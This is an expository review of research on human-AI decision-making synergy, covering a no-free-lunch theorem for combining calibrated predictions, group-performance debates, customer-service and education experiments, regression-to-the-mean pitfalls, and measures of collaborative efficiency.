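In their setup, each partner gives the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The probabilities are *calibrated*, so the answer is yes in 80% of the cases to which a partner gives 80%. Working alone, a partner answers yes whenever its probability is above 50%. A *collaboration strategy* is a fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into one answer. Peng and colleagues call a strategy *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate partner on every possible task, which is a much lower standard than synergy.

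"A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration" proves that every reliable strategy always defers to the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. Any other strategy will do worse than both partners on some tasks.

An example adapted from their proof shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI, both calibrated, each give a rounded estimate of the probability that a patient is ill.

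| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Answer of the more confident partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | healthy | 78% | 33% | ill (wrong) |
| 35 | ill | 78% | 100% | ill |
| 5 | ill | 100% | 33% | ill |
| 10 | healthy | 33% | 78% | ill (wrong) |
| 35 | ill | 100% | 78% | ill |
| 5 | ill | 33% | 100% | ill |

The doctor alone is wrong about the 10 patients in the first row and the 5 in the last row, so the doctor is right about 85 of 100. The AI is also right about 85. Siding with the more confident partner gives only 80 right answers, and so does averaging the two probabilities.

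The rule fails because one partner's confidence means something different once we know the other's. Of the 45 patients to whom the doctor gives 78%, 35 are ill, but none of the 10 to whom the AI gives 33% are. Someone who had studied past patients' records would know that patients with this combination are always healthy, and could diagnose all 100 patients correctly.

Peng and colleagues conclude that two partners can't be sure of combining their predictions successfully just because each knows how reliable it is. One solution is to use past cases to learn when each partner is right, given the other's prediction. Another is to have partners whose errors are independent. The classical theorem that a jury's majority vote is more accurate than a single juror's assumes such independence, but nobody can guarantee it between a person and an AI.

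Complete certainty is an exception because no further information can change it. A safe arrangement would therefore let one partner decide every case except those in which the other is certain. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to automatic line calls in tennis. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a partner who is right in 95% of such cases may be right less often in those where the two disagree.

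The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds across all tasks, but a rule can still produce synergy on a particular task. Siding with the more confident partner, for example, may work very well in one hospital and badly in another. Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they describe synergy as generally impossible for fixed rules that depend only on the partners' accuracy. The rules in the theorem use each partner's probability for each case, and many produce synergy on some tasks.

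The theorem also covers only fixed rules for yes-or-no questions, scored by the number of right answers. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two probabilities never gives a worse score than the worse partner's. A doctor who looks at the scan again before deciding isn't following a fixed rule, because the scan may contain information that neither probability conveys. The theorem doesn't show that the doctor will use this information well.

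### The dispute over human groups

Long before they studied people working with AI, psychologists argued about whether groups choose the best of their members' answers or produce a new one. A group shows an *assembly bonus effect* when it outperforms both its best member and any combination of its members' separate efforts.

In 1989, Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported on students who took course tests alone and then again in groups. Of the 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member. The researchers argued that they found this effect because their groups were experienced, the tasks were relevant and the rewards were real.

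A group can outscore its best member and still do worse than the best combination of its members' answers. Suppose three students each answer five of ten questions correctly, and for nine of the questions at least one student has the right answer. If the group gets seven right, it beats its best member by two, but a group that always recognized the right answer when someone had it would have gotten nine. Psychologists call that standard "truth wins".

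R. Scott Tindale and James Larson made this criticism in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992), which also contains a reply from Michaelsen's team. Tindale and Larson compared groups with their members question by question and found that the groups did not reach the truth-wins standard. They concluded from computer simulations and some new data that the 1989 study had very probably not found an assembly bonus effect, and that its groups had performed much like ordinary laboratory groups.

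Michaelsen's team replied that the simulation was incorrect, that the new data were too limited, and that the critics had exaggerated how well laboratory groups perform. Tindale and Larson repeated their position in a rebuttal. The objections to their simulation and data matter for judging whether the 1989 groups were unusual, but even if they are correct, a group can beat its best member overall just by choosing well among its members' answers.

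*Collective Cognition in Humans* looked for new answers more directly. In this study, groups outperformed their best members at reconstructing sentences. The researchers compared each word in a group's answer with the eight members' independent answers and labeled it "invented" if no member had given it. The same method could identify new answers from people working with an AI if the researchers had an independent answer from each partner.

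In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), people had to discover which number each of ten letters stood for by proposing equations and testing hypotheses. Groups of three to five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working separately, and they proposed more complex equations. These results suggest that members built on one another's ideas, although a group could also need fewer attempts by picking its best member's proposal at every step.

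Later researchers still disagreed. Propp describes two positions in *In Search of the Assembly Bonus Effect*: the view that members can combine their knowledge to produce something better than their separate efforts would, and the criticism that a group is at best as good as the sum of its parts. Pavitt sides with the critics in *Why We Still Have to Be Reductionists About Group Memory*, arguing that groups usually fall short even of that sum on tasks with an objective standard.

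### Does good choosing count as synergy?

The main argument that choosing the better answer counts as synergy is that choosing adds information. Someone with two different diagnoses still has to work out which one is right, and can't do that from either diagnosis alone. People may recognize the right answer to a mathematical puzzle as soon as they see it, but they can't verify a diagnosis that way by looking at a scan. The no-free-lunch theorem strengthens this argument because it implies that no simple rule for combining confident opinions can safely replace the person's judgment of the case.

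A manager who knows only people's solo scores can reproduce a selection effect, but not the choices of a doctor who accepts the AI's answer on one scan and overrules it on the next, because those choices depend on something about each scan.

The argument against is that choosing can never solve a case that both partners get wrong. If a hospital's most dangerous mistakes come from diseases that doctors and the AI both miss, a doctor who always chooses the better answer will still miss them. Choosing may not require the two to work together, either. A doctor and an AI could read scans separately, and a third person or a computer program trained on past disagreements could decide between them. If that worked just as well, the gain would come from the two independent readings, and showing the doctor the AI's answer would have added nothing.

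Choosing the better answer counts as synergy as defined here, because the person's decisions are better than those of either partner alone. Excluding it would also be a strange standard for yes-or-no questions, where one partner is already right whenever the two disagree. But the claim that people and AI can reach answers neither would reach alone needs separate evidence from cases that both would have got wrong. Most of the improvement in the endoscopists' diagnoses of colon growths came from choosing, so it does not support that claim.

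## Whether weaker or stronger decision-makers gain more

The selection effect predicts that weaker people improve with an AI while stronger people hardly change, so the gap between them should narrow. The idea that AI levels skill differences comes largely from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer support agents, summarized in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). An AI assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents improved by roughly 30 to 34%, and the most experienced agents hardly changed.

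A narrower gap between weaker and stronger decision-makers doesn't show synergy unless researchers know how well the AI does alone. Suppose the weaker half of a group rises from 60 to 70 with an AI and the stronger half stays at 80, so the gap narrows from 20 points to 10. If the AI alone scores 65, the weaker half did 5 points better with the AI than either did alone. If the AI scores 70, the weaker half may have just copied it. If the AI scores 85, both halves would have done better by always following it.

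### Alibaba's customer-service agents

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The 5,940 customer service agents in the experiment had less than a year's experience and handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems by text chat. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggestion unchanged, edit it or ignore it. The experiment ran for four weeks in early 2024, after four weeks in which nobody had the assistant.

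On average, agents with the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change. Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average rating before the experiment. The ratings before and after are for agents who received the assistant.

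| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Rating before | Rating after | Change | Estimated effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Third | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

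Part of this fits the selection effect, since the lowest-rated agents used the assistant most and gained most. But the highest-rated agents apparently got worse, and ignoring the assistant should have left their performance unchanged. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routine. They estimate that if these agents went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat, they would spend 27% more time away from a given chat while they dealt with other customers, though this estimate is only weakly significant (p < 0.1). Their replies would be 9% slower, and the share of customers who returned within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points.

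The experiment had no AI-alone arm, because the assistant never handled these chats without an agent. It can therefore show augmentation, but not synergy.

The size of the gain in the lowest fifth is also odd. Scaled up to full use of the assistant, the estimated effect is 2.14 points, which would raise these agents' ratings from 2.18 to about 4.3, higher than the best agents' ratings before the experiment. The assistant may be that good, but at least part of the gain has a simpler explanation.

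### Regression to the mean

When researchers sort people by a score that includes luck, the lowest group contains more than its share of unlucky people and the highest group more than its share of lucky ones. The luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement, so both groups' scores move toward the average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose half the people in an experiment have a true ability of 60 and half have a true ability of 80. On any test, luck adds or subtracts 10 points with equal probability, so the first group scores 50 or 70 and the second scores 70 or 90. The researchers sort everyone by their score on a test taken alone, then test them again with an AI that has no effect.

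| Group by solo score | Solo score | Average score with the useless AI | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Middle half | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Highest quarter | 90 | 80 | −10 |

The gap between the top and bottom quarters falls from 40 points to 20, so a researcher could easily conclude that the AI halved the skill gap by helping weaker decision-makers and harming stronger ones.

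A control group sorted the same way solves this problem, because regression to the mean then affects both groups equally. Ni and colleagues had a control group of 3,045 agents and describe their estimates as comparisons between treated and control agents in the same fifth. But the terms they list for their statistical model let the fifths differ only in how they respond to the assistant. They therefore appear to assume that, without the assistant, every fifth's ratings would have changed by the same amount.

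The figures also indicate that the estimates probably include regression to the mean. If each estimate compared a treated fifth with the matching control fifth, subtracting the estimate from the treated fifth's raw change would give roughly the control fifth's change. This gives −0.02 for the lowest fifth and +0.12 for the highest, whereas regression to the mean should have raised the lowest control agents and lowered the highest.

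The published data allow a rough estimate of its size. Agents had about 37 customer ratings each before the experiment, and single ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8, so luck would move a typical agent's average by about 0.3 points. The agents' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.65, so luck would account for about a fifth of the variance between agents. Even without an assistant, we would expect the highest fifth of agents to fall by about 0.17 points and the lowest fifth to rise by about 0.2.

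The decline of 0.16 in the highest fifth may be mostly luck, but the rise of 0.80 in the lowest fifth looks too large for that. However, agents with very few ratings are the most likely to land in the extreme fifths, and luck matters much more for them. Ni and colleagues also report that the pattern holds when they sort agents by other measures, such as speed, which counts against luck as the whole explanation. Comparing each treated fifth directly with its own control fifth would be much more convincing.

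### How to sort people without this error

The most direct remedy is to give everyone two solo tests, sort people by their scores on the first, and use the second as the baseline for measuring any gain. In the invented example, the lowest quarter would average 60 both on the second solo test and with the AI, so the false gain would disappear.

If researchers have only one solo test, they can use partial pooling, also called *shrinkage*, to pull the scores toward the average. In the example, luck accounts for half the variance, so each score should move halfway toward the average of 70. The 50 becomes 60 and the 90 becomes 80, which are the true abilities of those groups. With real data, researchers have to estimate how much of the variance is luck, and a wrong estimate leaves some of the error in place.

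*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covers 140 radiologists and the same pool of 324 patients as the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. In one of its two designs, 107 radiologists each read 30 patients' cases without AI and 30 others with it. The study defines a radiologist's gain as their average error without AI minus their average error with it. A radiologist who was unlucky on the unaided cases therefore has both a high unaided error and a large apparent gain, even if the AI had no effect. Sorting the radiologists by their error on 15 of their unaided cases and calculating the gain from the other 15 would avoid this bias. The data also include the AI's own predictions, so a researcher could test each skill group for synergy as well as augmentation.

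Studies can also sort people by something other than a test score, such as seniority. Two medical reviews did this, and neither found that AI made juniors and seniors perform equally well. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, neither junior nor senior radiologists improved significantly with the AI's help. The meta-analysis also includes results for the AI alone, but because neither group clearly improved, there is little leveling for those results to explain.

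*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior clinicians with AI were less accurate than senior clinicians with AI after adjusting for the type of scan (p = 0.005). Without that adjustment, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.165). Both groups had AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much either group gained from it or whether either was more accurate than the AI alone.

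### The education experiment

Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina and sorted them by schooling. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, and the more educated group had completed more than half of one. To solve a business problem, participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied a short report with a figure and a table, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

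The scores below are in standard deviations, measured from the average of less educated people without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.24 | +1.24 |
| More education | 0.55 | 1.38 | +0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.41 |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap. The difference between the two gains is more than three times its standard error, and regression to the mean can't explain it, because a person's schooling doesn't depend on luck in the task. Of the experiments here, this one gives the best evidence that weaker decision-makers gain more.

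The result fits the other half of the prediction less well, because the more educated group also gained a great deal. A simple explanation is that the AI was better than most people in both groups, so most of them had reason to adopt its answers. Of the participants who used the assistant, 64% included its full text in their reply, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. Both groups also ended up at a similar level, as they would if they were copying the same source.

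The main results include no AI-alone score, so they can't show whether people improved on what they copied. Such a score should have been easy to get, because the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant. They could have asked it to answer the email and graded the reply.

Cruces and colleagues tested whether the gain lasted by having everyone answer questions about the task without AI right after finishing it. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. More educated people scored only 0.07 higher, which could easily be chance. Among people who had earlier access to the assistant, the remaining gap between the two education groups was 0.20. So the less educated group kept a small part of its gain, but most depended on having the AI.

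Weaker decision-makers don't always gain more from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, because stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. They also cite a university debating competition in which stronger participants gained more. Someone replying to an email can adopt a finished answer, but a business owner has to choose which advice to follow and then carry it out, and stronger people may be better at that.

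### Keeping the human and the AI apart

All these experiments let people see what the AI had to say. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary advice with a procedure that hides the AI's answer, which its authors call the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the case without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

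The researchers tested this procedure on ten existing datasets in which some people had judged cases without AI and some had judged them with AI advice. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the solo answers of each possible pair of people and counted how often the result was right. The datasets contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. They cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI's accuracy ranged from 52% on the headlines to 87% on fake hotel reviews.

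Across all ten datasets, the procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), because people who saw the AI's advice tended to stick to their own answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time. A second person who hadn't seen the advice sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The second person rejected the AI's mistakes less often (47% compared with 80%), but the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

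This comparison isn't quite fair, because the procedure uses more labor. It needed the second person in 20 to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital would have to compare it with other uses of the same extra hours.

#### Results by skill

Five of the studies observed the same people with and without AI. The researchers divided each dataset's participants into thirds by solo accuracy and measured how much the procedure gained over ordinary advice when someone from each third went first. The gain was 8 percentage points for low performers (6.9 to 9.2), 3.2 for middle performers (1.9 to 4.6) and 1.9 for high performers (0.6 to 3.2).

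The two people and the AI make these gains as a group. A low performer who goes first doesn't decide any better, but the second person is usually more accurate and replaces many of their mistakes. When a low performer went first, the procedure beat ordinary advice by 17 points if the second person was a high performer, but did 1 point worse if the second person was another low performer. When a high performer went first, it did 5.6 points better with a high performer second and 2.9 points worse with a low performer second.

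The researchers had an AI-alone score for every dataset. The procedure reduced the shortfall where people with advice did worse than the AI and increased their lead where they did better. But the gains of 8, 3.2 and 1.9 points are relative to ordinary advice, so they don't show that any skill group beat the AI.

The researchers also sorted people by the same solo answers that they fed into the procedure, which makes luck a problem again. The gains in the separate datasets suggest that it mattered:

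| Dataset | Cases per person | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat arrests | about 21 | +11.5 | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Fake videos | about 10 | +8.4 | +4.0 | +0.9 |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 24 | +4.9 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 504 | +4.1 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 504 | +1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | about 14 | −0.1 | +1.2 | +8.4 |

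The order is reversed in the last row. These dermatologists diagnosed about 14 images alone, then the same images again with AI advice. Some of those in the top third must have been lucky the first time. That luck would tend not to carry over to their second diagnoses, but the new procedure still uses their first ones, so the procedure looks better than advice for this group.

Luck biases the results in the other direction when people answer and then revise, as they did with the fake videos. People who were unlucky at first mostly kept their wrong answers after seeing the advice, while the new procedure passed many of those cases to someone else, so the gain for low performers looks too large. With only ten videos each, a person who is right two thirds of the time would typically score about 15 percentage points above or below their true level by luck.

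The colonoscopy results are the most reliable for sorting people by performance, because each doctor judged 504 cases. Low performers still gained more, but by much less than in the headline figures, and the results come from only ten experts and eleven non-experts. The true difference in gains is therefore probably smaller than 8 points.

#### Weaker people did not take more advice

*Beyond AI advice* also tests whether low performers adopt more advice than high performers, as the selection effect requires. The researchers estimated how readily people accepted advice that contradicted them and how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. Neither differed systematically between low and high performers.

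At Alibaba, by contrast, the lowest-rated agents used suggestions in about twice as many chats as the highest-rated. The difference may be that the agents received regular customer ratings, while many participants in the other experiments had little feedback on how good they were. In the face-judging experiment by Caplin and colleagues, which did have an AI-alone score, the weakest people often didn't realize how weak they were, so they had no particular reason to defer to the AI.

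### When the AI repeats what a person already knows

Stronger people may also gain less because the AI has less to tell them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, develop this idea mathematically. For common ways of scoring errors, such as squared error, they show that the benefit of AI advice has two parts:

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds − cost of combining it badly

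The value of advice is how much an ideal decision-maker with the same knowledge as the person would improve after seeing it. The loss is how far the person falls short of that ideal. If the loss is larger than the value, the advice makes the person's decisions worse.

The mistake they study in most detail is counting shared information twice, which economists call *correlation neglect*. Suppose a doctor suspects a disease because of a blood test, and an AI that has seen the same test agrees. The doctor may treat this as two pieces of evidence when there is only one.

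An invented example shows who gains in their model. Two people each estimate an unknown quantity from clues that are equally reliable and have independent errors. General background knowledge counts as one more clue. The AI has four clues. The weaker person has three, one of them shared with the AI. The stronger person has eight, three of them shared with the AI. The table gives average squared error, so lower is better.

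| | Weaker person | Stronger person |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| AI alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| With AI, combined ideally | 0.155 | 0.107 |
| With AI, shared clues counted twice | 0.156 | 0.112 |

The weaker person learns three new clues and double-counts one, which does little damage. The stronger person learns one new clue and double-counts three, and does slightly worse than they would without the AI.

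Amin and colleagues give a formula for when a person who makes this mistake will benefit. Measured in clues, the AI's information must be greater than:

(background knowledge + person's clues) × (2 × share of the AI's clues that the person already has − 1)

To help the stronger person, the AI needs more than (1 + 8) × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or 4.5, clues. It has only four, so it does harm. When the person already has less than half of the AI's clues, this threshold is negative, so any AI helps.

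The model therefore predicts that, for a given overlap, an ideal decision-maker gains less the more they already know. If people double-count and the overlap is more than half, experts need a better AI than novices before it helps them. The selection effect doesn't imply this, because it depends on the assumption that experts safely ignore the AI.

The weaker person in the table shows synergy. With the AI, their error is 0.156, lower than both their own 0.250 and the AI's 0.200, because they combine the AI's clues with two that the AI lacks. So a larger gain for weaker people doesn't have to mean that they are copying the AI.

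A better AI would change this. If the weaker person still had a quarter of the AI's clues, an AI with more than eight clues would do better alone than with this person's help. Someone who combined the information ideally would still improve on the AI alone. So in this model, double-counting eventually makes it better to leave the person out.

The model assumes that people know how reliable they and the AI are, and that their only mistake is to treat shared information as independent. But in the datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, people mostly gave good advice too little weight, which is a different mistake. The experiments in this section didn't measure how much of the AI's information people already had, so they can't test the prediction directly. A researcher could test it by controlling which clues each person and the AI receive, then comparing novices and experts whose clues overlap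 equally with the AI's.

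## What each measure can justify

People use these experiments to support at least four different claims:

- Introducing AI advice will raise our average results.
- Human judgment adds value beyond the AI.
- This person works well with AI.
- Interaction beats simply assigning each case to a human or to the AI.

Each claim compares people using the AI with a different alternative, so good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

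### Claims about averages

An organization needs to measure only augmentation to show that AI advice will raise average results. It can randomly assign staff to work with or without the AI and compare the two groups' averages, without scoring the AI alone.

Both measures depend on the mix of staff. In the example where an AI scores 70 and people score 60 or 80 alone, the weaker half copies the AI, the stronger half ignores it, and both augmentation and CE are 5 points. If three quarters of the staff were weaker, they would average 65 alone and 72.5 with the AI as a group. Augmentation would then be 7.5 points, but CE would be only 2.5. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will match another hospital's result, even if it has the same AI and its staff use it in the same way.

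The claim that human judgment adds value beyond the AI requires comparing people using the AI with the AI alone. It can be true even when using the AI makes people perform worse. If people score 85 alone, the AI scores 75 alone, and people using the AI score 80, human judgment adds 5 points to the AI's score, but using the AI lowers people's score by 5 points. A positive CE supports both the claim that human judgment improves on the AI's average performance and the claim that the AI improves people's average performance, but either can be true without it.

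### Letting people sort themselves

The main argument for CE is that organizations benefit from better average outcomes. A retailer's profit depends on how well its planners order stock overall, not on whether any one planner beat both their own solo score and the AI's. If weaker planners follow the AI and stronger ones ignore it, the retailer gains without having to identify which planners are stronger.

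The objection is that a manager who knows the solo scores can get the same average without collaboration by giving the weaker half's cases to the AI. This would also free the weaker half for other work and spare the stronger half from reading advice they don't use.

Whether it works better for the manager to sort people or for people to sort themselves depends on who makes fewer mistakes about skill. In the 60/70/80 example, misplacing a person lowers the score on their cases by 10 points. A weaker person working alone scores 60 where the AI would have scored 70, and the AI scores 70 where a stronger person would have scored 80. The average is therefore 75 minus 10 times the share of people misplaced, whoever does the sorting.

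Suppose the manager uses a test on which weaker people answer each question correctly 60% of the time and stronger people 80% of the time. With three questions, even the best cutoff misplaces about 35% of people, and the average is 71.5. With 20 questions, the best cutoff misplaces about 16%, and the average is 73.4. Self-sorting beats the longer test only if more than 84% of people correctly judge whether to follow the AI. That is a lot to expect, given how many people overrated themselves in the face-judging experiment.

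The objection is therefore strong where an organization can test its staff and let the AI decide cases alone. It is much weaker where the law requires a human decision, or where staff and software change too quickly for test results to stay useful. In those cases, self-sorting may be the only way to get the gain.

The benchmark for CE is the best result from treating everyone the same, while the benchmark for the average CE_i is the average a manager would get by sorting everyone perfectly. In the inventory experiment, CE was about 0.05 and the average CE_i was about 0.02. The first is the relevant figure for a company that must choose one arrangement for all its planners, and the second for a company that could sort its planners perfectly for each product. Most companies would be somewhere between these two cases.

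### Claims about one person

Neither average can show whether a particular person works well with AI, which matters when a company decides whom to train, whom to assign to AI-assisted work, or whether to let an employee overrule the AI. Showing this requires the person's own CE_i, measured often enough to separate ability from luck.

Individual-level claims require many observations of each person. The inventory game might need about two dozen plays per person, and most participants in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* answered only three solo questions, too few to judge any one participant. A company that tested 100 employees briefly and promoted the five with the highest CE_i would probably promote several who had just been lucky.

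The result can also go out of date when the AI changes. A better AI raises the person's benchmark and may require a different skill. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* estimates how often people working with the AI got a question wrong that they would have got right alone. With GPT-4o, the more accurate of the two models, most of these errors occurred even though the AI's advice was correct. Skill at catching an AI's mistakes is less useful when the greater risk is answering wrongly despite its correct advice.

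Each participant in that data used only one model, so nobody knows whether the people who did well with GPT-4o would also have done well with Llama. The researchers found no sign that either model suited people of high or low solo ability better, but two people with the same solo ability may work better with different models. To find out, researchers would have to give each person several models and estimate how well each pairing works, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* proposes. Until then, a positive CE_i is evidence, at most, that a person works well with a particular AI on a particular kind of task.

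### Interaction compared with assigning cases

Even a reliable CE_i doesn't show that interaction was necessary. Suppose a doctor reads 90% of hand X-rays and 60% of chest X-rays correctly, while an AI reads 70% and 80% correctly. If half the X-rays are of hands, both score 75% alone. A doctor who scores 82% with the AI has a CE_i of +7. But a hospital that gave the hand X-rays to the doctor and the chest X-rays to the AI would score 85%, and the doctor would read half as many X-rays.

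The benchmark for this claim is therefore the best available rule for assigning cases. Campagner and colleagues describe research on *deferral*, in which an AI system learns which cases to hand over to a person. They also cite a proof that achieving synergy this way is computationally infeasible in general, so a real rule will often fall short of the ideal one. To test the claim fairly, researchers would develop the rule on past cases and then compare it with interaction on new ones.

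Assignment can help only if each partner is better at some recognizable kind of case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarizes related proofs by Donahue and colleagues. In their model, synergy is impossible if one partner is never worse than the other on any kind of case, or if neither partner's error rate varies by kind of case. Campagner and colleagues point out that the model covers only rules that give each partner a fixed weight. Interaction has its best chance of beating assignment when people depart from such rules, as when a doctor notices something unusual in one scan.

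*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* provides the most direct evidence so far, a 4.6-point gain over always using the more accurate partner for each question. This gain supports the claim only for questions that both partners would probably get wrong, not for a whole workload.

### Synergy as evidence of reliability

All these measures look back at cases whose right answers are already known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that this makes synergy a poor goal in itself. They make four criticisms:

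- Researchers have no adequate theory of how interaction produces synergy.
- Synergy can be calculated only after the fact, so it can't tell a doctor whether to trust the AI about today's patient. Nor does a past gain show what will happen after a software update.
- It measures only relative accuracy. Two poor decision-makers can show synergy by being slightly less bad together, and an overall gain can hide worse results for some group of patients.
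- It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs.

The complaint about size applies to the yes-or-no definition that they analyze, and CE already avoids it. Cost is a more serious omission. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

net gain = gain over the benchmark − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement an organization will accept for each unit of cost. If working with an AI adds 2 percentage points over the benchmark but takes three more minutes per case, a hospital that requires half a point per minute has a net gain of 0.5 points, while one that requires a full point per minute has a net loss of 1 point. Ferrario and colleagues want organizations to publish their λ and explain how they chose it.

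Ferrario and colleagues base their main proposal on *reliabilism*, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient usually can't check a diagnosis, but can reasonably accept it if the doctor and the AI together form a reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues would judge reliability from the process's past performance, from whether the task and data meet the field's scientific standards, and from practices such as training, monitoring and audits. Past synergy is one piece of evidence about performance. They call it "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it supports the claim that the process is reliable but doesn't make the process reliable.

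Human-AI decisions can be reliable without synergy. If an AI were perfect, a doctor who always followed it would be completely reliable, but the two together could not outperform the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic examiner who uses a tool to compare voices. The examiner and the tool usually agree, so combining them adds little, and every extra check must be documented for court. The laboratory can still be highly reliable because it limits the tool to suitable recordings and has colleagues review the work. For such reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

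#### What would count against the proposal

The case for the proposal depends largely on synergy adding information beyond the team's own accuracy. For example, doctors at two clinics might both be right 90% of the time when working with AI. At one, the doctors score 80% alone and the AI 85%, so CE is +5. At the other, the AI alone scores 95%, so CE is −5. A patient has the same chance of a correct diagnosis at either clinic, but the second clinic would be right more often if it used the AI alone.

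Ferrario and colleagues could reply that synergy shows that the partners correct each other's mistakes, which may keep the process reliable in the future. Researchers could test this by following many clinics and checking whether, among those that began with the same accuracy, the ones with more synergy stay more accurate after software updates. If they didn't, synergy would show how well a clinic uses its doctors and AI, but not how much a patient should trust the result. The paper has no such data, and the one-way advice experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the reply, because the gains depended heavily on how often the AI was right.

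A selection effect raises another problem. In the 60/70/80 example, patients get exactly the accuracy of whichever is better, their doctor or the AI, yet CE is +5, which would count as evidence that the process improves on either partner alone. Ferrario and colleagues define the process by its task, its AI and its rules for using the AI, and allow different qualified people to carry it out, so the average for that process may not describe any doctor a patient could see. This is a version of the *generality problem*, a long-standing objection to reliabilism. The same decision belongs to many processes of differing reliability, and it isn't clear which one should count. Reporting results for each doctor would largely solve the problem here.

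### When everyone improves but the group gets worse

Organizations sometimes combine several people's judgments. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* considers a manager who gives several experts the same AI forecast, lets each add their own knowledge, and averages the results. Averaging helps because one person's error can cancel another's. If everyone relies on the same AI, they share its errors, which averaging can't remove.

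Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, used a mathematical model, experiments and simulations to study how AI advice affects individuals and groups. AI advice made individuals more accurate, but made their answers more alike and reduced the knowledge they had that the AI lacked. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people with AI were far less effective than groups without it.

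*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives the general condition: a group becomes more accurate only if its diversity falls more slowly than the average individual error. For squared errors, this follows from an identity:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the variance of the individual estimates around the group's average.

A group can get worse even if every member shows synergy. Suppose each person's estimate and the AI's estimate have an average squared error of 100, and all the errors are independent and average zero. Anyone who averages their own estimate with the AI's then has an average squared error of 50, which is lower than that of either estimate alone.

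| People averaged | No AI | Everyone uses the AI | AI's estimate added once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 16.7 |
| 25 | 4 | 26 | 3.8 |

With 25 people, AI advice reduces the average individual error by 50 but reduces diversity by 72, so the group's error rises by 22. The loss would be smaller if people's errors were already similar, as they may be among doctors with the same training, or if the AI were more accurate. In the last column, people give their estimates before seeing the AI's, so its advice doesn't reduce their diversity, and the AI then counts as one more member of the group.

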